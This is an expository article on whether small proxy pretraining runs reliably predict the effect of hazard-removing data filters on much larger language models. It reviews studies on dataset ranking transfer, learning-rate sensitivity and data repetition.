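# Whether small training runs predict how well hazard filters work on frontier-scale language models

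## How hazard filters are tested, and what a small run could predict

A hazard filter removes text about a dangerous subject, such as biological weapons, from a language model's training data. A model that never reads about a subject should know little about it, so a user who gets past the model's other safeguards should learn little about the subject from it. Researchers can test a filter by training one model on the filtered data and another on the full data, then comparing the two. This comparison costs too much for the largest models, so developers make it on small models and infer what would happen at full size. Researchers disagree about how reliable these inferences are.

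### Pretraining, loss and compute

Pretraining is the first stage in making a language model. Software splits the training text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and the model predicts each token from those before it, using adjustable numbers called parameters. After each batch of text, the training algorithm shifts the parameters slightly in the direction that would have improved the predictions.

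The loss measures how wrong a model's predictions are. For a single token, it is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next. Researchers average this over a text. A model that always gives the right token a probability of one half has a loss of 0.69, and one that always gives it one tenth has a loss of 2.30, so lower is better. Researchers can compute the loss separately on medical articles and philosophy papers to see roughly what a model has learned about each subject.

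The cost of a training run is its compute, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), the elementary sums that the chips perform. A common rule of thumb puts it at

compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens.

With a fixed compute budget, a larger model must be trained on less text. Compute-optimal training divides the budget between model size and data to make the final loss as low as possible. In practice, this means growing the model and dataset together, at about 20 tokens per parameter. Researchers often call this the Chinchilla ratio, after the DeepMind model that made it known. At this ratio, a model ten times larger needs ten times as many tokens, and so a hundred times the compute.

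In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) kept to this ratio with models of 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters, which implies roughly 1.2 billion to 36 billion training tokens. Other developers train well past it. The 6.9-billion-parameter models in *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) were each trained on 550 billion tokens, or about 80 per parameter. These models are the usual reference point for a "7B" filtering experiment.

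### How a hazard filter works

The designer of a filter first divides knowledge into a forget domain, which the model should not learn, and a retain domain, which is everything it should still learn. The difficult part of the retain domain is the material closest to the forget domain, because text on the two looks alike.

In Rathi and Radford's experiments, the forget domain is medicine and the nearest retain domain is biology. They chose medicine, which is harmless, as a stand-in for a dangerous domain because they could not train models large enough to show any dangerous capability. O'Brien and colleagues studied something closer to the hazard, which they call biothreat proxy knowledge. It consists of facts about virology, genetics and laboratory technique that are not dangerous in themselves but go along with knowledge that is. They measured it with WMDP-Bio, a public multiple-choice test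 with four options per question.

The filter then needs a way to recognise forget-domain text. O'Brien and colleagues built theirs in two stages, because carefully reading each of the hundreds of millions of documents in a corpus would take a lot of compute. A language model first drew up a blocklist of key terms from 24,453 documents on the forget domain. About 92 per cent of pretraining documents contained fewer than two of these terms and stayed in the corpus without further review. The rest could go to a classifier, a small model that estimates the probability that a document belongs to the forget domain. The designer sets a threshold, and the filter removes every document that scores above it. The whole procedure used less than 1 per cent of the training run's compute.

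A filter can also work on single tokens. Rathi and Radford's classifier scores each token in its context, so it can filter out one sentence on catheters and keep the rest of a web page. They tried two methods. Loss masking keeps the token in the model's context but does not train the model to predict it, while removal replaces the token with a blank marker. Token filtering suits hazardous passages that are short and scattered through harmless documents, because a document filter must either discard the whole document or keep the passage.

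Either kind of filter makes two kinds of error, and the threshold trades one against the other. Recall is the share of the hazardous text that the filter catches. The hazardous documents that it misses, and on which the model therefore trains, are leaked documents. Precision is the share of the removed text that really was hazardous. Take an invented corpus of one million documents, of which 1,000 are hazardous. With a high threshold the filter might remove 1,000 documents, 800 of them hazardous: recall is 80 per cent, precision is 80 per cent, and 200 documents leak. With a low threshold it might catch 990 of the hazardous documents but take 30,000 harmless ones with them. Recall is now 99 per cent and only 10 documents leak, but precision has fallen to about 3 per cent, and most of what the corpus has lost is ordinary science. (At a fixed recall, the number of leaked documents also grows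 with the corpus, which matters for the view that small runs overstate a filter's effect.)

Filter designers differ in how much they choose to remove. Rathi and Radford by default chose the threshold with the best F1 score, an average that weighs precision and recall equally. When they filtered more aggressively, the models did worse on the retain domain as well. O'Brien and colleagues preferred to remove too much rather than too little. Their stronger filter dropped every document that the blocklist had flagged, 8.42 per cent of the pretraining corpus, without using the classifier. In a short final phase of training, which gave extra weight to instructive and specialist text, the blocklist alone removed 9.36 per cent of documents, and adding the classifier reduced this to 4.96 per cent.

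Recall figures need some care because researchers can only measure recall against labels that a person or another model supplied. Rathi and Radford point out that their labels mark text *about* medicine, whereas they want to remove text that makes a model better *at* medicine. The two overlap heavily but not completely, so a filter with high measured recall may still pass some text that improves the model's medical ability.

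### Why a frontier developer has no unfiltered twin

A controlled comparison is affordable at 7 billion parameters. O'Brien and colleagues trained an unfiltered baseline with the same architecture as their filtered models and the same total of 550 billion training tokens. Filtering shrinks the corpus, so they repeated a small part of the filtered data to reach that total. The filtering gap is the difference in performance between the filtered model and the baseline on the forget domain.

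A frontier developer would have to pay for its largest training run twice to get the same evidence. The second model would have no commercial purpose and would contain the knowledge that the developer wanted to keep out. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, also note that a developer may discover poor filtering only at the end of a long run, and may then have to retrain from scratch.

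Rathi and Radford suggest that a developer could offer the public a filtered model and give vetted users a fully capable version, made by training the filtered model on the removed material. This would produce something like a pair of models to compare, but only after the developer had committed to a filter. The second model would also be an imperfect baseline, because it would have been trained on the hazardous text at the end of its training instead of throughout.

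Developers therefore use small, cheap pretraining runs, called proxy runs, to predict the result of the large target run. Most proxy runs train models with between 100 million and 7 billion parameters. At this size, developers can afford to train the baseline and test many filters. For instance, Rathi and Radford trained a series of 521-million-parameter models at thresholds that removed from 3 to 50 per cent of all tokens.

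Small models can suffer from a floor effect. If a model does no better than random guessing on a test even without a filter, the test cannot show what a filter does. Rathi and Radford had this problem with every model below 1.8 billion parameters, so they relied on loss for those models. O'Brien and colleagues trained until their baseline answered half of the WMDP-Bio questions correctly, compared with a quarter for random guessing.

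### The distance between proxy and target

Developers of the leading closed models publish little about model size or the amount of training text. Anthropic gives no parameter counts. Huxiu's *8万亿，梁文锋也开始卷“超大”* (2026), a Chinese technology article, repeats industry estimates, first reported by the Financial Times, that Claude Mythos 5 has about 8 trillion parameters. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) gives the amount of training text only as "More than 10 trillion tokens", the top band on a European Union form. That band has no upper limit. Maynard compared such filings in July 2026 and found a model with 3 billion parameters in the same band as Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.5.

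Developers publish better figures for open-weight models, which anyone can download. *DeepSeek-V4* (DeepSeek-AI, 2026) reports 1.6 trillion parameters and 33 trillion training tokens for its larger model. That model is a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only part of its network for each token, in this case 49 billion parameters. Kimi (2026) presents Kimi K3 as the first open model to reach 2.8 trillion parameters. It uses 104 billion of them per token, according to Kimi's model card.

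These models have about 100 to 1,000 times as many total parameters as a 7B proxy, though the two open models use only about 7 and 15 times as many on each token. Compute is a fairer comparison because it accounts for both the parameters used per token and the amount of training text. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI development, estimates that the largest known training run, for xAI's Grok 4, used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The other compute figures below come from the rule of thumb given earlier.

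| Training run | Parameters per token | Tokens | Compute (FLOP) | Grok 4's compute as a multiple |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rathi and Radford, smallest | 61 million | 1.2 billion | 4 × 10¹⁷ | about 1 billion |
| Rathi and Radford, largest | 1.8 billion | 36 billion | 4 × 10²⁰ | about 1.3 million |
| O'Brien and colleagues | 6.9 billion | 550 billion | 2.3 × 10²² | about 22,000 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 49 billion | 33 trillion | 1 × 10²⁵ | about 50 |
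| Grok 4 | – | – | 5 × 10²⁶ | 1 |

A 7B run on the scale of O'Brien and colleagues' thus uses a little over four orders of magnitude less compute than the largest known run. A compute-optimal 7B run, which trains on a quarter as much text, uses about five orders of magnitude less. The gap to the newest models is probably larger. Epoch AI estimates that the training compute of frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, or tenfold roughly every 17 months.

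### Three predictions

A developer might want a proxy run to predict any of three things about the target run.

- **Ranking:** which of two filters will work better. This is enough for choosing a filter.
- **The size of the filtering gap:** how much less the filtered model will know than an unfiltered one. This tells the developer what the filter buys in return for the text it costs.
- **Remaining capability:** how well the filtered model itself will do on the forget domain, whatever the baseline would have done. The danger to the public depends on this quantity.

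A proxy run can succeed at the first and fail badly at the last. Suppose a developer tests filters A and B on a small model, using a four-option test where guessing scores 25 per cent, and we could also see the results at full scale. The numbers are invented.

| | Proxy run | Target run |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered baseline | 50% | 90% |
| Filter A | 27% | 62% |
| Filter B | 33% | 74% |
| Filtering gap for A | 23 points | 28 points |

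Filter A beats filter B at both sizes, so the predicted ranking was right. The gap for A was larger than predicted, but by no more than five points. However, a developer who expected the large model to match the proxy run's 27 per cent, which is barely above guessing, would have released a model that answers 62 per cent of the questions correctly.

Remaining capability equals the baseline's score minus the gap, and here the baseline rose by 40 points while the gap grew by 5. Even a developer who could forecast the gap perfectly would still need to forecast the baseline's score, because nobody trains the baseline model at full scale.

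If filters are ranked only by their effect on the forget domain, one that deletes nearly everything comes out best. A useful ranking has to compare filters that do equal damage to the retain domain, so Rathi and Radford plot loss on medical text against loss on biology text for each filter.

### Compute slowdown

Differences in loss are hard to compare across model sizes because loss falls more and more slowly as compute grows. Lowering loss by 0.1 may take a modest amount of extra compute for a small model and an enormous amount for a large one. Researchers therefore often express a difference in loss as the amount of compute needed to make it up.

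The compute slowdown is the number of times less compute an unfiltered model needs to reach the filtered model's loss on the forget domain. If a filtered model trained with compute *C*_f reaches a certain loss, and an unfiltered model reaches the same loss with compute *C*_b, the slowdown is *C*_f / *C*_b. Suppose that a filtered model uses 10²¹ FLOP and ends with a loss of 2.8 on medical text, and that an unfiltered model gets to 2.8 with only 10¹⁹ FLOP. The slowdown is 100. (Rathi and Radford's appendix prints the fraction the other way up, which would give 0.01, but their headline figures follow the form used here.)

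To find *C*_b, Rathi and Radford train unfiltered models at several sizes, plot loss against compute with both axes logarithmic, and read off the point where the line meets the filtered model's loss. Such lines are nearly straight, which means that the unfiltered loss follows a power law, *L* ∝ *C*^(−α), with a small exponent α. It follows that

slowdown = (*L*_f / *L*_b)^(1/α),

where *L*_f and *L*_b are the losses of the filtered and unfiltered models at equal compute. With α at 0.05, a value chosen for illustration, a filtered loss 26 per cent above the baseline's already amounts to a slowdown of about 100. Small differences in loss therefore become large slowdowns, and measured values, which the section on the view that small runs understate a filter's effect reports, run into the thousands.

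A slowdown describes the filtering gap, and a model with a large slowdown can still be very capable in the forget domain. If a filter slowed a 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP run by a factor of 100, the model would match an unfiltered model trained with 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP in that domain. That is still about 200 times the compute of O'Brien and colleagues' unfiltered 7B baseline.

### Four views of proxy runs

Researchers hold four main views of what proxy runs show. The first is that proxy runs rank filters correctly, so that the dataset that gives the better small model also gives the better large one, a property called ranking transfer. The second is that they understate a filter's effect, because the filtering gap widens as models grow. The third is that they overstate it, because a larger model can learn more from the few documents the filter misses. The fourth is that they measure the wrong thing, since loss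 on medical text or a multiple-choice score may reveal little about whether a large model could help someone carry out an attack.

The claim that small runs understate how well a filter works on larger models conflicts with the claim that they overstate it when both concern the same filter and measure, though each might hold over a different range of model sizes. Rathi and Radford found that filtering became more effective as models grew to 1.8 billion parameters, but they acknowledge that the trend could reverse in much larger models. Casper and colleagues say it is unclear whether larger models, which learn more from each example, will need more extensive filtering.

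## The view that small runs rank training data correctly

Ranking is the least demanding of the three predictions, and developers already depend on it. Before a large run, they usually do a small proxy run on each candidate dataset to decide which sources to include, how strictly to remove duplicate text and how much low-quality text to discard. Choosing a hazard filter is the same kind of decision. Researchers have compared ordinary datasets far more often than hazard filters, so most of the evidence that rankings carry over to large runs comes from ordinary data.

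### How often a small model picks the better dataset

Magnusson, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *DataDecide*, ran the most extensive test. They trained models on 25 datasets at 14 sizes, from 4 million to 1 billion parameters. Some datasets were well-known collections of web text, and others were variants made by leaving out a source, mixing two collections in different proportions, or making a quality filter stricter or looser. Every model trained on 100 tokens per parameter, five times the compute-optimal ratio. At 1 billion parameters they trained three models per dataset, changing only the random seed, which determines the initial parameters and the order of the text. They ranked the datasets by the average score of these three models on ten multiple-choice benchmarks, then tested how well the smaller models' results predicted that ranking.

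Their measure of success was decision accuracy:

decision accuracy = pairs of datasets in which the small models pick the right winner ÷ all pairs.

The 25 datasets form 300 pairs, and guessing would rank half of them correctly. Rankings from models of 150 million parameters were right for about 80 per cent of the pairs, although each model took only about 2 per cent of the compute of a 1-billion-parameter model. Accuracy rose fairly steadily with every tenfold increase in compute. It also depended heavily on the benchmark. On ARC Easy, a set of school science questions, models with 100,000 times less compute than the target already gave useful rankings, but on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, rankings from small models of any size were little better than guesses.

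A developer could instead train several small models on each dataset, fit a curve to their results and extrapolate it to the target size. In principle this is better, because the curves can show that one dataset will overtake another, which a comparison at a single size cannot. Magnusson and colleagues tried eight versions of this method, and none gave better decisions than a single-size comparison using the same compute. They infer that the ranking of two datasets seldom changes between the small sizes and 1 billion parameters. But they also saw the measured trends cross often, and found it hard to tell real crossings from noise. *Blu-WERP (Web Extraction and Refinement Pipeline)* (2025), which describes a system for cleaning web text, cites the same experiment as evidence that small-scale rankings do not carry over reliably. The two interpretations are based on the same figures but differ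 on whether one wrong choice in five is acceptable.

### Scoring small models by likelihood

Part of the error comes from how benchmarks score answers. A model gets a question right only if it gives the correct answer a higher probability than every alternative. Training on better data may raise the probability a small model gives to the correct answer from 5 to 20 per cent, but its accuracy will not change if a wrong answer still comes first. Magnusson and colleagues therefore also scored the small models by the probability they gave to the correct answer, while still ranking the 1-billion-parameter target models by accuracy. On two programming benchmarks, decision accuracy rose from near chance to about 80 per cent. On several benchmarks, it exceeded 80 per cent with 0.01 per cent of the target's compute. Two mathematics benchmarks did not improve, and for proxies close to the target's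 size, accuracy usually predicted the ranking better.

They had similar success with the total probability a model gave to all the listed answers, right and wrong. They suggest that this total may reflect how much text on the subject the model was trained on, since the wrong answers to a question usually come from the same subject as the right one. If so, the total would be a natural measure for a hazard filter.

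*Signal and Noise* (Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues, 2025) reanalysed the same models on 30 benchmarks, scoring them in bits per byte, the negative logarithm of the probability of the right answer divided by the answer's length in bytes. When 150-million-parameter models were used to predict the 1-billion-parameter ranking, this scoring raised decision accuracy from 77.0 to 83.7 per cent on the 30-benchmark average and from 74.3 to 95.3 per cent on HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning. These figures slightly overstate the improvement, because the paper scored the large models in bits per byte too. It is easier to predict which large model will give the right answers a higher probability than which will answer more questions correctly. One of the 30 benchmarks, MedMCQA, uses questions from medical entrance exams, so it is close to the forget domain in Rathi and Radford's filtering experiments.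 On MedMCQA, models of only 60 million parameters ordered 86.6 per cent of pairs correctly.

Heineman and colleagues also worked out why some benchmarks give poor rankings. They defined a benchmark's signal as the gap between the best and worst models' scores, divided by the mean score. They defined its noise as the standard deviation of one model's score over the last few saved copies of a training run, also divided by the mean. The ratio of signal to noise predicted decision accuracy, with a correlation of 0.79, though neither quantity did by itself. So a ranking is trustworthy when the datasets differ by much more than the scores fluctuate.

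*Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) reports that loss on generic text correlates poorly with benchmark performance. This is a reason to test a hazard filter by computing loss on forget-domain text, or on the answers to forget-domain questions.

### How small the proxy can be

Khaddaj, Engstrom and Mądry (2025), in *Small-to-Large Generalization*, examined how far the agreement between small and large models extends. They used ten datasets, six from single sources such as Wikipedia and four that automatic methods had selected from a larger pool. On each dataset they trained a 760-million-parameter reference model and proxies of various sizes, the smallest with 40 million parameters, all at the compute-optimal ratio. Then they checked whether the datasets that gave the proxies a low loss on six sets of test text also gave the reference model a low loss.

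The losses of 57-million-parameter proxies, which took 175 times less compute than the reference model, generally agreed closely with the reference model's. The 40-million-parameter proxies agreed with the reference model on four of the test sets but did badly on SQuAD and TriviaQA. These smaller proxies took 370 times less compute than the reference model and had 19 times fewer parameters, though they are often described as 370 times smaller. The failure on TriviaQA matters here because TriviaQA tests factual knowledge, which is also what a hazard filter is supposed to remove.

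Khaddaj and colleagues also found that a proxy model can rank datasets well by loss on a benchmark where its accuracy is no better than guessing. A developer may therefore still be able to rank filters using models that score at chance, which supports Rathi and Radford's reliance on loss for their smaller models.

*Optimizing Pre-Training Data Mixtures with Mixtures of Data Expert Models* (Belenki, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) studied how much of each source to put into a training corpus. Small proxy models ranked the mixtures roughly as larger ones did when the measure was loss on a single training domain. Larger proxies and longer training greatly improved the ranking when the measure was an average over varied domains, including some absent from the training data. The study used proxies of 280 million parameters, trained on 5 billion tokens, to choose mixtures for models of 1 billion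 parameters trained on 100 billion tokens.

In *Olmix*, Chen, Murray and colleagues (2026) estimated the minimum proxy size while preparing the training data for Olmo 3, a family of open models. They used Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings, 0 for unrelated rankings and −1 for reversed rankings. Based on average performance over 52 tasks, proxies with 1 million parameters had a correlation of only 0.73 with targets of 1 billion, while proxies with 15 million or more exceeded 0.89.

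Comparing hazard filters is one of the harder cases, because the ranking has to cover both the forget domain and the retain domain. A proxy model large enough to show which filter removes more medical knowledge may still be too small to show which one does less harm to knowledge of biology, chemistry and everything else.

### The learning-rate objection

To make the comparisons fair, the researchers in all these experiments changed the data and kept the other training settings the same or set them by model size. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?* that this is a mistake. The best learning rate, which determines how far the parameters move at each training step, differs between datasets. A developer will tune it before a large run, so the proxy should predict which dataset will be best after tuning. A comparison at one fixed learning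 rate may favour whichever dataset happens to suit that rate.

They tested this on 23 data recipes. Ten were mixtures from the Pile, a public collection of text from many sources, and six of these each left out one source, such as the medical papers in PubMed Central. Three more were standard web corpora, six blended better and worse web text in different proportions, and four were versions of the DCLM-Baseline corpus with more repetitive documents removed. The target models had 774 million and 1 billion parameters, and the researchers tuned learning rate, batch size and weight decay separately for every recipe. This took more than 20,000 training runs, including the proxy runs.

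In one comparison, a model of 125 million parameters did better when trained on DCLM-Baseline than on a more strictly deduplicated version. With a slightly higher learning rate, the stricter version produced a better loss and a better average score on five benchmarks. Both learning rates were close to optimal and typical of what practitioners use.

Wang and colleagues explain the reversal with a single training step. Let η be the learning rate. The step changes the loss on the test text by approximately

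change in loss ≈ −η*a* + ½η²*b*.

The first-order term contains *a*, the dot product of the training and test gradients, which measures how well the direction that improves the model on the training text also improves it on the test text. The second-order term contains *b*, which measures how the slope of the test loss changes along the step. When *b* is positive, a long step lowers the test loss by less than the initial slope alone would give, or even overshoots. Doubling the learning rate doubles the first term but quadruples the second, so the second matters more as steps get longer.

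Suppose that dataset A has *a* = 1.0 and *b* = 20, and dataset B has *a* = 0.9 and *b* = 10. These values are invented. With a learning rate of 0.01, the loss falls by 0.0090 on A and by 0.0085 on B, so A looks better. With a learning rate of 0.05 it falls by 0.0250 on A and by 0.0325 on B, so B looks better. The order changes at

η = 2(*a*_A − *a*_B) / (*b*_A − *b*_B) = 0.02.

Neither dataset has changed, and a developer who tried only one of these learning rates would have no sign of a problem.

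How common such reversals are depends on how similar the datasets are. The reversal that Wang and colleagues found was between two versions of one corpus. In *DataComp-LM*, the project that produced DCLM-Baseline, Li, Fang and colleagues (2024) trained 1.4-billion-parameter models on three very different corpora: DCLM-Baseline, RedPajama and C4. They used five combinations of learning rate and weight decay, with some learning rates differing tenfold. On their main average of 22 tasks, DCLM-Baseline always came first, by between 3.0 and 5.3 points, with RedPajama second and C4 third. On a wider average of 53 tasks, C4 beat RedPajama by 0.1 points in one of the five settings.

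### Training proxies at a very small learning rate

A very small learning rate should fix this problem, because it makes the formula's second-order term almost vanish, so the ranking depends on *a* alone. Wang and colleagues recommend rates of about 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁶ for proxies, compared with a standard rate of 3 × 10⁻⁴ for a 125-million-parameter model. The rank correlation between the proxies and the tuned 774-million-parameter targets was below 0.75 at the standard rates. It rose above 0.92 at rates below 10⁻⁴ for all three families of proxy model they tried.

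The remedy works only if the first-order term ranks datasets the same way at different model sizes. Wang and colleagues measured the term directly over the first 2,000 steps of training, and at small learning rates its values in the 125-million- and 774-million-parameter models correlated above 0.98. They also proved a version of the result for random-feature models, simple networks in which training adjusts only the last layer. If such a model is wide enough and its learning rate small enough, it will very probably rank two datasets by the lowest loss each could ever give. The proof does not extend to the transformers that developers train, so the case for the remedy depends mainly on the experiments.

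The results for individual subjects are more worrying for anyone who has already tested a hazard filter at standard learning rates, because the rank correlation at those rates was near zero or negative in many of the Pile's domains. Belenki and colleagues, by contrast, found single-domain rankings fairly stable. They did not tune each large model separately, which may account for some of the difference. Their mixtures also differed in how much of each source they contained, which probably has a large and consistent effect on the loss for that source. A hazard filter is similar, because it directly changes the amount of forget-domain text.

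It is less clear that very small learning rates suit tests of hazard filters. Wang and colleagues say that a complete model would learn too slowly at these rates for them to be practical. A proxy trained this way mostly measures how closely the training text resembles the test text. It could therefore show which filter leaves more medical text in the corpus. It is unlikely to show whether a model will remember a fact from a handful of leaked documents, since a model has to learn a good deal before it can remember such facts. A sensible compromise would be to run each filter at several learning rates, including a very small one, and to distrust any ranking that changes between them.

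### What 80 per cent means for two similar filters

An average over 300 pairs mixes easy comparisons with hard ones. The 25 datasets that Magnusson and colleagues used include some corpora with little in common and some near-duplicates that differ only in the threshold of a quality filter. In a hypothetical split where half of the pairs were easy and the small models got 98 per cent of those right, they would need only 62 per cent on the hard half to reach 80 per cent overall. The signal-to-noise result implies that the errors are concentrated in the hard pairs.

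Noise alone can make small runs rank two filters in the wrong order. Magnusson and colleagues found that, for some datasets, the scores of 1-billion-parameter models that differed only in their random seed had a standard deviation of up to 2 percentage points. If scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 2 points, and filter A is truly better than filter B by 1 point, a developer who trains one model on each will see A score higher only about 64 per cent of the time. Averaging three models per filter raises this to about 73 per cent, and reaching 95 per cent would take about 22 models per filter. This calculation assumes that the true ranking is the same at both sizes, so any real effect of scale would add to the effect of noise.

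Bits per byte and other likelihood measures reduce the noise, and so does averaging over the last few saved copies of each model. A very small learning rate also makes the results depend less on the seed. It has a limit, however. Wang and colleagues derive an upper bound for a safe learning rate that is proportional to the smallest difference in *a* between any two of the datasets. As two filters become more alike, the bound falls towards zero, while rounding errors in the computer's arithmetic prevent the learning rate from following it all the way. (The bound assumes the worst case, so similar filters may keep their order at higher rates than it allows.)

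When small runs misrank two ordinary datasets of nearly equal quality, the mistake does little harm, because the developer still gets a dataset almost as good as the best. A similar mistake could do more harm with hazard filters. A filter with 98 per cent recall lets through twice as many hazardous documents as one with 99 per cent, yet small models trained on the filtered data might get indistinguishable scores. If a larger model learns more from those documents, treating the two filters as equivalent would be a serious mistake.

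Small runs are therefore better for choosing a shortlist of filters than for choosing the best one. They should easily distinguish a good filter from a useless one, because the two filters' effects on the forget domain differ by far more than the noise. A result from one pair of small models is weak evidence about which of two thresholds for the same classifier is better. The developer could test the best few filters on a larger proxy, as Wang and colleagues assume when they calculate how much worse the best dataset on a shortlist is than the best overall. With standard learning rates and few datasets on the shortlist, that difference could exceed 0.25 in loss.

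### Tests with larger targets

Most of this evidence comes from target models of about 1 billion parameters, and little comes from larger ones. The table lists the largest target models on which each group compared datasets. The compute figures come from the studies or from the rule of thumb given earlier, and the last column compares them with Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4.

| Study | Largest target | Datasets compared at that size | Compute of target (FLOP) | Grok 4's compute as a multiple |
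|---|---|---|---|---|
| Khaddaj and colleagues | 760 million | 10 | 7 × 10¹⁹ | about 7 million |
| Wang and colleagues | 1 billion | 23 | 1.2 × 10²⁰ | about 4 million |
| Magnusson and colleagues | 1 billion | 25 | 7 × 10²⁰ | about 700,000 |
| Nezhurina and colleagues | 1.7 billion | 9 | 3 × 10²¹ | about 160,000 |
| Li and colleagues | 6.9 billion | 10 | 5.7 × 10²¹ | about 90,000 |
| Koh and colleagues | 7 billion | 2 | 4 × 10²² | about 12,000 |

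Li and colleagues ran the best test so far above 2 billion parameters in 2024. They compared ten ways of selecting web text and calculated Pearson's correlation, which is 1 when the results at two sizes lie on a rising straight line. The correlation with the target models, which had 6.9 billion parameters, was 0.838 for proxies of 412 million parameters, 0.956 for proxies of 1.4 billion and 0.982 for proxies of 2.8 billion. The smallest proxies used about 285 times less compute than the target models. These figures are encouraging, but they cover only ten datasets with a fixed training recipe at each size, so the objection about tuning applies to them too.

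In *open-sci-ref-0.02*, Nezhurina, Raj and colleagues (2025) trained models of 130 million to 1.7 billion parameters on nine corpora, with 300 billion tokens each. The conventional web corpora ranked in broadly the same order at every size, and the gaps between them widened as the models grew. But one unconventional corpus rose from near the bottom of the ranking to the middle, and the researchers warn against ranking data by proxy runs at a single size.

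Koh, Suk and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting LLM Reasoning Performance with Small Proxy Model*, report results for models of up to 32 billion parameters, but these provide little evidence about whether dataset rankings transfer from small models to large ones. In the tests at 13 and 32 billion, they varied how long the models had trained on a single dataset. At 7 billion, they compared only two datasets, because training another pair of models with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters on a trillion tokens took thousands of hours on specialised chips. In their test with 25 datasets, the target models had 1.2 billion parameters, and they ranked 80.8 per cent of the pairs of datasets correctly using a new likelihood measure. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, from May 2026, again used the 1-billion-parameter models from *DataDecide* as targets.

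There is a precedent for a relative gap this large between proxy and target. The step from 4 million to 1 billion parameters in *DataDecide* covers a factor of about 100,000 in compute, more than the factor of 22,000 between O'Brien and colleagues' 7B filtering runs and Grok 4. Proxies with 7 billion parameters also score above chance on many more tests than those with 4 million. However, nobody has checked whether rankings that hold between two small sizes also hold between 7 billion parameters and the frontier. Koh and colleagues point out that reasoning ability often appears reliably only above 7 billion parameters. If two filters differed mainly in their effect on how well a model reasons about the forget domain, their proxy runs might show no difference.

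## Cases in which the better dataset changes with scale

Some rankings reverse because one dataset is better for small models and short runs and another is better for large models and long runs, not because of noise or a badly chosen learning rate. Researchers can partly predict the scale at which these reversals happen. The clearest cases come from comparing filtered web text with the raw text it came from. Filtering raises the average quality but leaves less text, and the amount of compute determines which matters more.

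### Common Crawl with and without filters

Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) asked in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* which dataset gives the lowest loss when compute is unlimited. They drew a random sample of 670 million tokens from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and applied five common filters to it. The last column of the table shows how many times a model can train on each filtered dataset in the time it takes to train on the raw sample once.

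| Filter | Share of tokens kept | Tokens kept | Passes per pass over the raw sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common English words | 50.4% | 338 million | 2.0 |
| Repeated lines and phrases | 45.3% | 304 million | 2.2 |
| English pages only | 28.2% | 189 million | 3.5 |
| RefinedWeb (these three and similar rules) | 13% | 87 million | 7.7 |
| DCLM-Baseline (RefinedWeb, deduplication and a quality classifier) | 2.1% | 14 million | 48 |

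They trained models of 15 million parameters and up on each dataset, with separate runs of different lengths. They also tuned weight decay, which limits overfitting by keeping parameters small. They scored each model by its average loss on three other collections of text.

As compute grew, the raw sample went from the worst choice to the best. At 15 million parameters, it still gave higher loss than four of the five filtered datasets after 100 billion training tokens, and the gap showed no sign of closing. At 330 million parameters and above, it gave lower loss than all five if training went on long enough, and this happened earlier in larger models. The lowest loss overall, 3.37, came from a 1-billion-parameter model trained on the raw sample.

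Mohri and colleagues tested whether DCLM-Baseline had done worse only because 14 million tokens is so little text. They used 100 million tokens of it, more than the RefinedWeb version contained, and the raw sample still gave better results with a large enough model and enough training.

### Repeated text loses value

An earlier study, *Scaling Laws for Data Filtering* (Goyal, Maini and colleagues, 2024), found the same reversal in models that match images with captions. It compared a pool of 128 million image-caption pairs with the best-matched tenth, as chosen by a popular filter. At 128 million training samples, counting repeats, the model trained on the filtered set scored 7.5 percentage points higher on average across 18 tasks. Beyond about 450 million samples, the unfiltered pool gave better results. By then, a model trained on the filtered set had seen each pair about 35 times, while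 one trained on the full pool had seen each pair fewer than four times.

Goyal and colleagues describe the loss of value with a half-life. On first sight of a set of data, a model's error falls with the number of samples *n* roughly as *n*^(−*b*), so a larger *b* means more useful data. After *k* repeats, *b* shrinks to

*b* × (½)^(*k*/τ),

where τ is the number of repeats that halves it. In their fits, *b* started at 0.18 for the best tenth of the pool and 0.10 for the fourth-best tenth. After four passes, the best tenth had become less useful than fresh data from the fourth. The best policy therefore changed with the length of training: keep the top 10 per cent for up to 100 million samples, the top 20 per cent for up to 350 million, and the top 30 per cent beyond that.

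Repetition can mislead a developer who tests datasets with short runs. A run with a sixteenth of the target's tokens also repeats a scarce source a sixteenth as often, so the source looks more valuable than it will be. Zhou, Alazraki and colleagues (2026), in *Repetition Mismatch*, tested a remedy, which is to shrink every source by the same factor as the run. If the target run has *T* tokens, a share *h* of which comes from a source of *n* tokens, then the small run repeats that source

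(*T*/16 × *h*) / (*n*/16) = *Th*/*n* times,

exactly as often as the target run. They used this to choose how much general web text to mix with Wikipedia articles for a 1.17-billion-parameter model. The share chosen with the shrunken sources was within 0.10 of the best one, compared with an error of 0.85 without the correction.

However, their small and large runs used models of the same size, and repeating data hurts larger models more. Wang and Kanamori's *Selecting Repetition Counts Across Model Scales in Data-Constrained Pretraining* (2026) found that a 50-million-parameter model did better with 16 passes over a mathematical and scientific corpus than with 8. At 520 million parameters, 8 passes gave a loss about 0.5 lower than 16 in all twelve paired runs, while using half the training tokens. *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (2026) reports that the penalty for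 repetition grows more than proportionally with the ratio of model size to unique text.

*Datasets, Documents, and Repetitions* (Fang, Pouransari and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence against an early reversal. Ten passes over DCLM-Baseline beat a single pass over RefinedWeb, which is ten times larger, at every compute budget tested, up to models of 12.6 billion parameters trained on 252 billion tokens. This required stronger weight decay for the repeated text. Fang and colleagues expect the result to reverse when data is much scarcer than compute, as it was in the study by Mohri and colleagues. The two studies are therefore compatible, and the point at which the better dataset changes depends on both the size of the model and how much text a developer has for each parameter.

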